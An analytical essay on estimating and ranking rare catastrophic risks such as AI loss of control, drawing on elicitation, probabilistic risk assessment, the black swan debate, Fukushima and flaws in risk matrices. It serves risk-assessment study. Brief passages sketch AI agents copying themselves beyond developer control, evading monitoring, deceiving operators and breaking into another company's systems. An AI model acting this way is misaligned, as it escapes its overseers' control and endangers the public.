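The obvious weakness of the method is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it for the LHC. Keeping the other numbers from the one-in-a-billion example and changing only this one gives very different answers:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| certain | about 1 in 1,000 |
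| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

A physicist could fairly argue for the bottom row, because finding an error in a proof that black holes are harmless gives no positive reason to think they are deadly. Ord and colleagues reason similarly that their method doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, because with no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing overconfidence than for supplying a replacement figure. But even a small chance that the method is right matters. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take the expert's one in a billion at face value and a 10% chance that they should use one in a million, the average is about one in ten million, a hundred times the expert's figure.

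On a risk matrix, the correction often doesn't change the rating, because one in a billion and one in a million both fall in the lowest band. It matters more when the argument is weaker than a physicist's. Suppose the House of Lords committee's argument from the limits of existing AI systems implies a five-year chance of catastrophe of one in 10,000. If the argument has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it is wrong, the total is about 2%, which is two bands higher on the British scale. These figures are invented, but a 20% chance of error is not excessive for a forecast about a technology that has surprised many forecasters.

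### How people put numbers on rare events

Where no calculation exists, analysts ask experts to estimate the probability, as in the Delphi survey of AI specialists. This method, called elicitation, has problems with small probabilities, both when experts give their estimates and when analysts combine them.

Many forms require a whole percentage, so an expert who believes the chance is one in 10,000 has to write either 0 or 1. If 20 experts hold that view and five of them round up, the average is 0.25%, which is 25 times what any of them believes. Having experts answer "one in how many?" avoids this but may lead them to give much smaller answers. People also tend to give a higher total when a question lists the ways an event could happen than when it names only the event, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked.

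Earlier estimates also influence later ones, an effect called anchoring. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, describe how a first estimate from a colleague or a preliminary analysis keeps later judgements too close to it, even when new information supports a different one. They also warn of optimism and of commercial pressure, since a team that rates its own AI system as risky may delay its launch. They discuss ordinary company failures, such as biased decisions, but nothing suggests that people are less prone to anchoring when they estimate the risk of extinction, where they have even less evidence to correct it.

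The way experts' estimates are combined can change a risk's rating. If four experts say 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, their ordinary average is 2.8%, which scores 3 on the British scale. Their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 0.3% and scores 2. The ordinary average depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, while the geometric mean can give too little weight to a well-founded warning. An organisation should publish the individual estimates along with whichever average it uses.

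Analysts can check weather forecasters against their record, but it is hard to check experts' very low probabilities this way. A forecaster who gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to each of a thousand independent events should expect only one to occur, and there is a 37% chance that none will, even if every probability is correct. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet. Forecasting tournaments mostly score questions that resolve within months or a few years, and there is only weak evidence that skill at these carries over to much longer questions.

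### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that cites a probability of extinction to justify restrictions should therefore be able to show where the number came from. They consider the three possible sources and find each inadequate.

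One way to estimate a probability is from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable group of events. The extinction of other species and the effects of earlier technologies are possible comparisons, but the estimate would depend largely on which one was chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that no existing comparison is close enough to yield a usable frequency.

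A low probability can also be trusted if it rests on a good theory. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid because they understand gravity and can track the object, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI development could lead to extinction. Researchers have more to go on when they estimate parts of the overall probability. They can test whether a model will try to deceive its operators, or how often a monitoring system catches such attempts, and each result helps them estimate how likely some of the ways to disaster are.

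That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too close to guesswork to deserve the authority of a number. They argue that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on unique or very rare events, and the arithmetic of scoring supports them. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen loses 0.0001 points, while one who gives 0.01% loses almost nothing. Their scores would be hard to tell apart in a tournament, even though one probability is a hundred times the other. The best answer is to test forecasters on intermediate events, such as when AI systems reach a certain ability, and to put less trust in the final forecasts of those who keep getting these wrong.

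Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who choose to study extinction are more worried about it than most. That is plausible, and the Delphi study of AI specialists acknowledges a similar bias in its own panel. But Murphy and Matthews describe incentives inside companies that push estimates down, so whether an estimate is too high or too low probably depends on who gives it.

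Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that governments should set the estimates aside and choose policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* contains a general reply to this kind of reasoning, based on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert opinion. They can't avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options, since a government that declines to act because the numbers are unreliable is still behaving as if the risk were low.

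Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof is on those who want a ban, because a ban takes away people's freedom. That answer is fairly strong against a burdensome restriction that makes sense at a 5% risk but not at 0.05%. It is much weaker against monitoring or research, which restrict very few people and could improve the estimates. Their argument gives good reason to distrust a single estimate, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

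### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Nuclear engineers faced a similar shortage of cases in the 1970s because few reactors had had serious accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual solution to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study's engineers broke a reactor disaster into smaller events, such as a loss of power followed by the failure of a backup, estimated a probability for each, and combined them. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, works because parts such as pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

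*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI systems. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each of these at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harms become possible. They then trace each harm step by step from the system to its victims. They estimate probability as a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, rather than a precise figure, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind every choice.

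A simplified example shows how the steps combine. All the figures are invented:

- An AI agent tries to copy itself outside its developer's control during a given year: 10%.
- The developer's monitoring misses the attempt: 10%.
- The copy finds enough computing power to keep running: 10%.
- People fail to stop it before it does great damage: 10%.

Multiplying four probability estimates of 10% gives one in 10,000. But if each figure could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, the product could be as low as one in 1.2 million or as high as one in 120. The errors would probably partly cancel out, but hardly enough to make the result precise.

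The steps also depend on one another. An AI system that can evade monitoring is probably also good at finding computers and avoiding shutdown. If the last two figures rise to 50% for such a system, the total becomes one in 400, which is 25 times higher. An assessor who treats the steps as independent will therefore greatly underestimate the risk, which is the kind of modelling error that Ord and colleagues warn about.

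Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits AI less well than it suits a power station. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and the system may develop ways to fail that nobody put on the diagram. They compare AI to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their method favours breadth over depth, so assessors may catch a risk that a narrower study would miss but will know less about each one. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, add that well-calibrated estimates for each step are difficult to get from specialists. These estimates are still guesses, though breaking a catastrophe into parts makes them easier to check and correct.

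### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Assessors can only estimate the scenarios they have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters price them.

The idea comes from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the American programme that backs such insurance asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions gave the street corner, the time of day, 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. No such attack has happened, but with that much detail an insurer can look up which of its customers are inside the affected area.

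In the proposed system, an agency writes a story and sends it to the underwriters, who estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do. The agency adds the result to its overall estimate of the risk, publishes it and starts on another story. In simplified form, the expected loss per year is

λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + …,

where λ is the expected number of events of one kind per year and ξ is the average loss from each. An AI-assisted attack that happened once in 500 years and cost $50 billion would add $100 million a year. An analyst who counted only past events would add nothing. In the model, an analyst who speculates casually catches a fraction π of the imagined risk and so falls short by (1 − π)λξ. With a π of 20%, that is $80 million a year.

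The writers and underwriters work separately so that the underwriters can be sceptical. A writer who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is poorly placed to judge how likely it is, and vivid detail tends to make a story feel more probable, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Carpenter and colleagues expect the separation to calm exaggerated fears as well as uncover neglected risks. They accept that it could fail if the underwriters were also over-anxious. An analyst who had never heard the story might then make a better decision.

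The model measures the casual analyst's shortfall against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk, so it can't show that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these errors average out to zero. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were also asked mainly about losses, which are easier to estimate than frequency, so the exercise offers little evidence that underwriters can judge how often an unprecedented event will happen. Carpenter and colleagues also caution that real attacks may come in clusters, that writers may favour dramatic stories, and that a misaligned AI system might avoid the scenarios that people have prepared for. The proposal's most dependable benefit is probably that it would produce a longer list of things that could go wrong.

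### Rating the knowledge behind the number

All these methods can produce the same low number from very different evidence. The risk researcher Terje Aven argues that analysts should therefore rate the strength of knowledge, meaning how good the evidence behind a probability is, and report it separately from the probability. *Expressing and Communicating Uncertainty in Relation to Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Flage and Aven, 2009) suggests four tests. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and the process is understood well enough to predict it. It is weak if the analysis fails badly on one or more of these tests, and moderate in between.

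Without this rating, a register would show only the first two rows of the table below, and the two risks would look identical. The AI scores are hypothetical.

| | Large asteroid impact | Bounded loss of control of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood over five years | 1 (below 0.2%) | 1 (below 0.2%) |
| Impact | 5 (catastrophic) | 5 (catastrophic) |
| Strength of knowledge | strong | weak |
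| Evidence | tracked orbits, old craters, a well-tested theory of gravity | no past cases, disputed expert judgement |
| Most important assumption | astronomers have found nearly all the large objects | AI systems cannot yet resist a determined shutdown |

For AI, the weak rating is hard to dispute. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note a lack of stable scientific consensus about the most advanced systems, which alone would fail one of the four tests. The rating means that the score could change quickly, and that the true likelihood could be higher or lower than the register shows. An official can leave the asteroid entry alone until astronomers find something new, but should check every few months whether the AI entry's main assumption still holds.

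Rating the strength of knowledge also takes judgement, so an official who wanted to play down a risk could call good evidence weak. Written reasons for the rating make this harder to do unnoticed. The National Risk Register already attaches a confidence rating to each score, so an AI entry would only need to add a sentence or two naming the assumption on which the score depends.

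## Is AI loss of control a black swan?

People often call a risk a "black swan" when the evidence behind its low rating is weak. The phrase refers to the black swans that Europeans found in Australia, having been certain that all swans were white. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about uncertainty, made the phrase popular with his book *The Black Swan*. Some people take the label as a reason to ignore a risk, and others as a reason to prepare for the worst.

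### Taleb's three conditions

In the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb sets three conditions for a black swan. It is outside normal expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people invent explanations that make it look predictable. His examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the 9/11 attacks and the spread of the internet.

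It is not clear that AI loss of control meets the condition about expectations, because legislators and officials already anticipate it. The House of Lords committee described it in 2024, and the British science department includes loss-of-control scenarios in its risk register. Stix and colleagues point out that a California law, Senate Bill 53, includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI must identify and report. A European Union code of practice lists it as a risk for companies to assess and reduce.

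A defender of the label could reply that Taleb asks whether the past points *convincingly* to an event, and that a law is not evidence. This is fair for a strict loss of control, such as human extinction, which has no precedent. It is much weaker for a deviation, the mildest degree, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems. A deviation would also lack the extreme impact that a black swan requires, so only the more severe degrees could qualify.

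Nobody can check the condition about explanations until the event has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to explain it. In *The curse of the Black Swan*, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart (2016) also doubt that this condition separates black swans from other events, because historians explain almost every event afterwards. They find the condition about expectations hard to apply too. Before the September 11 attacks, people had discussed the possibility of hijackers flying an airliner into a landmark, and in 1994 terrorists seized a plane and were widely believed to be planning to crash it into the Eiffel Tower.

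Taleb partly answers this in a footnote, saying that no event is a black swan for everyone. The 9/11 attacks were one for the victims but not for the hijackers. An AI disaster could likewise surprise a ministry that had never considered it but not a safety team that had rehearsed it. Surveys of risk managers use the term much more loosely. Allianz Commercial's *Business Black Swans* (2026) defines black swans as "unexpected or unforeseen", yet its 3,338 respondents chose the most plausible ones from a list.

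### Different ways to be surprised

Terje Aven, who proposed rating the strength of knowledge behind a probability, builds the observer into his definition. For Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, a black swan is an extreme event that is surprising relative to what someone knows and believes. He distinguishes three kinds:

- **Unknown unknowns** are events that nobody has thought of. When manufacturers began selling a new kind of refrigerator gas in the 1930s, nobody knew that it could damage the ozone layer.
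- **Unknown knowns** are events that other people know about but the assessors don't. The hijackers' plan was one for American officials.
- **Events judged negligible** are on the assessors' list, but with such a low probability that nobody believes they will happen.

Haugen and Vinnem (2015) argued, in response to an earlier version of this scheme, that only unknown unknowns should count as black swans and that wider definitions lead to poor risk management. Their narrow definition makes it harder for a company to excuse ignoring a warning by calling the result a black swan. But the wider definition is more useful for finding out why an organisation was surprised, since not knowing about a risk and dismissing it need different remedies.

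AI loss of control is not a black swan on the narrow definition, because people have described it, although it could still happen in a way that nobody has thought of. On Aven's definition, it would be a black swan for any organisation that had never heard of it or had rated it negligible. The term "emerging risk" describes AI loss of control better and is less dramatic. *Emerging risk* (Flage and Aven, 2015) links the term to known unknowns, which are dangers that people recognise but don't yet understand well.

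In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, Paté-Cornell (2012) distinguishes black swans, which come from a lack of knowledge, from "perfect storms", which come from chance. A perfect storm is a rare combination of known factors, so it can surprise people even though every cause is familiar. Suppose a factory floods only when a very high tide, a severe storm and a blocked drain coincide, and each occurs on one day in a hundred. If the three are independent, the factory will flood about once in 2,700 years. If half of severe storms block the drain, it will flood about once in 55 years.

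An analyst can assess a perfect storm by measuring how often each factor occurs and whether the factors tend to occur together. There are no such frequencies for a black swan, so an organisation has to rely more on watching for warning signs and being able to respond. Paté-Cornell notes that standard decision theory combines both kinds of uncertainty into one probability, but a decision-maker may also dislike not knowing the odds. For example, someone might reasonably worry more about a risk that experts put anywhere between 0.01% and 10% than about one they are sure is 1%.

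Paté-Cornell mainly objects that industry and governments use the "black swan" and "perfect storm" metaphors as excuses to wait for an accident before acting. Claims Journal (2012), an insurance publication, gives the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as an example of this.

### The Fukushima tsunami estimate

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 13 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, whose main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. The tsunami knocked out the cooling systems, and reactor cores melted. Three years earlier, engineers working for the plant's operator, TEPCO, had calculated that an even higher flood was possible. Yet TEPCO said after the disaster that its staff "could not possibly have imagined" such an earthquake and tsunami.

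TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) explains where that figure came from. In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research body warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake could happen anywhere along an ocean trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none was on record. Regulators later told operators to check their plants against tsunamis that were possible but extremely rare. In 2008 the engineers modelled an 1896 earthquake from further north as if it had happened off Fukushima, and calculated a flood of up to 15.7 metres at a plant TEPCO had prepared for 5.7 metres.

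The engineers presented this to two senior managers, Sakae Muto and Masao Yoshida, in June and July 2008. They suggested a breakwater that would cost tens of billions of yen and take four years to build, and that might reflect a larger wave towards neighbouring communities. Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. In the meantime, TEPCO would keep using the society's existing assessment method. The managers believed this method was already cautious, and nobody had established what kind of earthquake that stretch of the trench could produce. According to TEPCO, staff thought of the 15.7 metres as "a tsunami height with no probability".

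Evidence from later trials makes the decision look less careful. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) reports that another manager who opposed the figure admitted to prosecutors that he had no particular scientific grounds for opposing it. Yoshida, who headed the department, called himself "almost an amateur" in the subject. The tsunami engineers had so little access to their superiors that their group manager encouraged them to start smoking so they could talk to the superiors in the smoking room.

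In 2009 the engineers proposed a body within their department to coordinate the countermeasures its separate groups were working on. A colleague objected that they could not ask busy manufacturers to design for an undetermined water level. The level was undetermined because Muto had sent the question away for study. When the company showed its calculations to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, it had raised some pumps but built nothing that could stop a 15.7-metre flood.

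The accident therefore fits Aven's description of an event judged negligible, because the managers had a figure, a mechanism and a proposed remedy but did not believe the flood would come.

TEPCO's best defence is that no official body had foreseen the actual earthquake, a magnitude 9 that ruptured several sections of the fault at once. Outside experts had also disagreed about the 2002 warning, and one said that whether to design for it was "a difficult question". The earthquake may well have been close to an unknown unknown. But the plant needed protection from deep water whatever kind of earthquake caused it, and the engineers had already calculated a flood deep enough to cover the site.

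A different decision in July 2008 might not have prevented the accident, because a breakwater would have taken four years to build and been ready only in 2012, after the accident. Sealing buildings or moving backup power to higher ground might have been quicker, but the engineers who gave the warning specialized in seawalls and breakwaters, and reactor engineers would have had to suggest those other measures. In *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the Japanese government's Investigation Committee blamed the scale of the disaster on a combination of failures in prevention, preparation and response, so the accident was also partly a perfect storm.

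### What this means for a register of AI risks

Officials can prepare for the effects of an AI failure that nobody has yet described. Taleb recommends making systems robust to errors instead of trying to predict better. A risk register could include an entry that names a consequence but no cause, such as "hospitals lose all their AI systems for two weeks". The entry's owner would ask each hospital how long it could work without those systems and who has the authority to switch them off.

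Other failures will be known to someone but missing from the register. An AI company might discover during testing that a model can evade its monitoring software, but not tell the officials who write the register. The remedy is disclosure, which the California law requires for some incidents. Officials also need regular contact with the engineers who do the testing, since managers can easily fail to pass a report on.

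If a failure has been described but rated negligible, someone should challenge the rating. A member of the earthquake research body whom TEPCO consulted said the company could ignore the 2002 warning only if it had positive evidence for doing so. He suggested looking along the coast for sediment left by past tsunamis. An official who puts a strict loss of control in the lowest likelihood band could follow the same rule by writing down the evidence, such as tests in which AI systems failed to copy themselves out of a secure network. An independent reviewer would then try to refute it.

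The challenge also needs a deadline. TEPCO did not send its formal request to the civil engineers' society until June 2009, almost a year after Muto's decision, and it kept using the old assessment method in the meantime. In February 2009, a recalculation by that method raised the expected tsunami height only from 5.7 to 6.1 metres. A good challenge may well confirm the low rating, because most events that experts consider negligible never happen.

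Ordinary failures can also combine to cause a loss of control. Suppose an AI agent still has access rights from an old project, the monitoring software is down for maintenance, and the engineer who could stop the agent is on leave. Each of these might be harmless alone. Stix and colleagues warn that malfunctions could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

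Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, connects such cases to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts closely affect one another, small failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw. A register that lists risks one at a time will miss these interactions, but listing every combination is impractical because even 20 faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Analysts can start with faults that share a cause, such as a power cut that disables both the monitoring software and the shutdown switch. Chin also suggests Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding ways the people and software controlling a system could give it a wrong instruction, or none, even when no part has broken.

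### Two arguments that rely on the label

People have imagined AI loss of control in some detail, and hundreds of specialists have estimated the chance of something close to it. Some people still call it a black swan and argue that, because nobody can assess a black swan, there is no need to plan for one. They rely on a common definition. *What Is “Deep Uncertainty” And How It Relates To “Black Swans”*, from the risk-management institute ISRM, applies the term to catastrophes whose probability nobody can state. But *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction* rules out probability judgements only for possibilities that people have not even imagined, and AI loss of control is not one of these.

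Those estimates may be poor, but planning doesn't always require good ones. A hospital's generator is useful whatever cuts off the power. Poor estimates are a stronger argument against an expensive defence designed for one scenario, because a mistake could waste most of the money. TEPCO's managers therefore had some reason to hesitate over the breakwater, but much less reason to take no other precautions.

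The opposite argument is that AI loss of control is a black swan, so governments must plan for the worst. But nobody can say what the worst is. Planners can always imagine something worse than their current scenario, and their scenarios would not include an unknown unknown. Planning for one disaster can also leave a country exposed to others. Taleb's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along the route of the previous German invasion, which the next German army went around.

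Planning for the worst can also do more damage than the event that prompted it. Mueller and Stewart compare 9/11 with the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight from Canada, which killed 280 Canadians, about the same share of the population as the United States lost in 2001. Canada responded by tightening airport security and opening a police investigation, while the United States invaded Afghanistan. Mueller and Stewart argue that, judging by past experience, the war was likely to kill far more Americans than the attack had. They can't show what would have followed a milder response, but they are right that governments often treat a freak event as the first of many. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it treated every minor deviation as a sign that extinction was approaching.

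Taleb also argues that societies should not risk total ruin, even when it is very unlikely. But this argument depends on the size of the loss, so it would apply equally to a catastrophe everyone expected.

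## Does a risk matrix rank unlikely catastrophes correctly?

A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order even when people rate each one sensibly. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed this in 2008, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, by comparing the grid's colours with expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A matrix can misplace any kind of risk, but the errors can be enormous for an unlikely catastrophe, because it falls in the lowest likelihood band and the highest impact band, which are both open-ended.

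### How few comparisons are safe

The simplest matrix has two likelihood bands and two impact bands. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5. Risks high on both scales are red, risks low on both are green, and the rest are yellow. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late that explains Cox's proofs, points out that nobody can rank two risks of the same colour without more information, so choosing between them amounts to flipping a coin.

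Different colours help less than one might expect. A yellow risk with a likelihood of 0.9 and an impact of 0.45 has an expected loss of about 0.41, while a red risk with 0.55 on both scales has about 0.30. Only a comparison between red and green is always right, because every red risk has an expected loss of at least 0.25 and every green one has at most 0.25. If risks fall evenly across the grid, the chance that a random pair consists of one red and one green is

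2 × ¼ × ¼ = 1/8.

Cox wrote that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of random pairs of risks. This doesn't mean users get the rest wrong. A red risk usually has a higher expected loss than a yellow one, but the colours don't show which pairs are exceptions.

### Why a consistent matrix makes rare risks green

Cox then asked what conditions a matrix should meet if its colours are to agree with expected loss even roughly. He proposed three:

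- **Weak consistency:** every red risk has a higher expected loss than every green one.
- **Betweenness:** a slight increase in both likelihood and impact never moves a risk straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks with the same expected loss have the same colour, at least where that colour is red or green.

Under weak consistency, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. For example, two neighbouring cells might both cover likelihoods from 0.25 to 0.5, with the green cell covering impacts from 0.25 to 0.5 and the red cell covering impacts from 0.5 to 0.75. A green risk with a likelihood and an impact of 0.49 would then have an expected loss of 0.24, while a red risk with a likelihood of 0.26 and an impact of 0.51 would have an expected loss of only 0.13.

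The row of lowest likelihood can't contain a red cell either, because likelihoods there go down to zero. At a likelihood of 0.001, even the worst possible impact, 1, gives an expected loss of only 0.001, and many risks in the green corner exceed that. Cox proved from all three conditions that the whole row of lowest likelihood must be green and that the row above it can't contain any red. The same holds for the two columns of lowest impact. Under these conditions, a three-colour matrix with three or four bands on each side can have only one colouring.

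A logically consistent matrix therefore gives the rarest risks the lowest priority, whatever harm they could do. This is reasonable if the impact scale has a maximum. If the worst possible loss is 1 and the lowest likelihood band ends at 0.2, no risk in that band can have an expected loss above 0.2. This reasoning doesn't apply to the British scale, because its top impact band has no upper limit. A risk in its lowest likelihood band can have any expected loss, so no single colour would be right for the cell that combines the lowest likelihood with the highest impact.

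Ohio rated real disasters with a matrix close to Cox's colouring. Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, surveyed the disaster plans of American states, Canadian provinces and nine countries. In Ohio's matrix, an event with "little to no probability in next 100 years" could score at most 2 out of 5, so a nuclear accident that unlikely would have ranked below a coastal flood or a wildfire, even if it destroyed the state. Mamuji and Etkin blame such methods for systematically underestimating risk, and they are right about Ohio, because a five-point scale can't show how much worse a destroyed state is than a flooded coast.

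Other plans had likelihood scales that didn't go low enough. In five American states, the rarest category had an annual probability above 10%, compared with below 0.001% in Arizona and the Netherlands.

### When the rarer risks are also the worse ones

Cox's most alarming result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises, which statisticians call a negative correlation. Suppose that, on the two-by-two matrix, every risk follows the rule

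frequency = 0.75 − severity.

Four risks on that line look like this:

| Severity | Frequency | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | yellow | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | green | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | green | 0.140 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | yellow | 0.065 |

Every yellow risk on the line has a lower expected loss than every green one. A committee that dealt with yellow risks first would therefore put every yellow-green pair in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right on average.

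Catastrophes are usually rare, because people don't tolerate anything both frequent and disastrous for long. They redesign it, ban it or stop doing it. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) observe in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that risk management has made hazards with serious consequences rarer, so we should expect frequency and severity to be negatively correlated in most places where people use a matrix. A register that lists both minor AI malfunctions and a strict loss of control would have the same pattern.

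Vatanpour and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs in practice. They took twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread, used Canadian data on how common each was, and gave each a severity between 10 and 100,000. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still put the real infections in roughly the right order. A reversal appeared only when they added four invented infections, based on a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these as medium risks, with expected harms of 0.21 and 0.50, and a real virus with an estimated harm of 10 as a low risk.

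They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but limited in scope for these data. That seems fair, although the test had a weakness. On their severity scale, the Epstein-Barr virus, which seldom makes people seriously ill, had 900 times the expected harm of HIV because it was so common among donors. A doctor might reject that comparison before blaming the matrix, since expected loss is a good standard only if the severity figures are sound.

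### A trillion-pound loss that scores 5

Many organisations go further than plotting risks on a grid and multiply the two scores to get one number for ranking. Mamuji and Etkin list Indiana, Ireland and Sweden among the governments that multiply probability by impact. With the British bands, multiplication can put an unlikely catastrophe far too low, as two invented risks show:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
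|---|---|---|
| Chance over five years | 0.1% | 20% |
| Loss | £1 trillion | £2 billion |
| Score | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Expected loss | £1 billion | £0.4 billion |

Risk A has two and a half times the expected loss of Risk B but less than a third of its score. Risk A would still score 5 if its loss were a hundred times larger, because 5 is the highest score possible in the lowest likelihood band. A 20% chance of losing £20 million would outrank Risk A, with a score of 4 × 2 = 8, although its expected loss is only £4 million.

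A risk matrix can also wrongly rank the rarer event higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox, based on an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, yet they are rated "medium" and the weekly spill is rated "high". The matrix user judges each spill separately, and both frequencies fall in the top band, so the ratings don't reflect how much more often the small spills happen.

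Much of this trouble comes from treating scores as quantities. On the British scale, a likelihood score of 4 means a probability at least 25 times higher than a score of 1. The numbers are labels for bands, and multiplying them can give different answers depending on which end the numbering starts from. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel's review of 30 oil-industry papers. A high score meant a serious risk in 25 of the papers and a minor one in the other five.

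Suppose a matrix has five bands each for likelihood and impact. A catastrophe is in the lowest likelihood band and the highest impact band, and a milder risk is in the second-lowest likelihood band and the middle impact band. If 5 is the most serious score, the catastrophe gets 1 × 5 = 5 and the milder risk gets 2 × 3 = 6, so the milder risk ranks first. If 1 is the most serious score, the catastrophe gets 5 × 1 = 5 and the milder risk gets 4 × 3 = 12. Lower products now rank higher, so the catastrophe ranks first.

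### Bands without limits and risks in slices

An open-ended top band hides progress in preventing catastrophes, as well as the differences between them. A safeguard that cut the possible deaths from 10 million to 10,000 would leave the impact score at 5, so a manager who wanted to report a lower score would do better to work on a smaller risk. JPT gives the example of an oil company's matrix whose top band starts at $20 million and so also includes a $50 billion disaster on the scale of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill.

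Dividing a risk into several entries can lower its rating without making anyone safer. Suppose a bounded loss of control has a 0.8% chance over five years, which scores 2 for likelihood. If officials list five separate ways it could happen, each with a 0.16% chance, all five entries score 1. If the matrix multiplies likelihood by impact, and the impact score is 5, one risk scoring 10 has become five risks each scoring 5, and none of them may get much attention.

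CAUL OER Collective's textbook *Investigating and managing uncertainty in occupational health and safety* warns against such "salami slicing", which means dividing a system into parts so small that the assessment makes no sense. This can happen unintentionally. The British register, for example, lists tidal, river and surface-water flooding separately, which makes sense because they need different defences. But a matrix has no rule for adding the entries back together. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, no given number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

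An official can guard against this by also recording and rating the total for the whole family of scenarios. Lumping unlike risks together causes the opposite error. A single entry for "AI failure" would score far too high because it would combine the high likelihood of minor malfunctions with the impact of the worst case.

### The case for using a matrix anyway

Risk matrices are quick to use and easy to explain, which helps when one committee has to consider risks as different as floods, fraud and software faults in an afternoon. The National Health Service, for example, wants a matrix that staff in different jobs can use with consistent results. Vatanpour and colleagues think the main benefit is that staff discuss what could go wrong and how well prepared they are. They would use the matrix only to inform decisions.

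Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reached a similar view about AI. They reviewed ten techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for companies trying to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They strongly recommended only three, including risk matrices, because matrices allow comparison and help to set priorities. But they warned that none of these techniques would be sufficient for catastrophic risks, which they loosely defined as harms such as several million deaths.

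There is little evidence that risk matrices lead to good decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that they improve risk-management decisions, and Krisper would replace them entirely with quantitative methods. Weather services can at least check their matrices against real storms, and Taggart and Wilke (2025) propose a way to do so in *Warnings based on risk matrices*.

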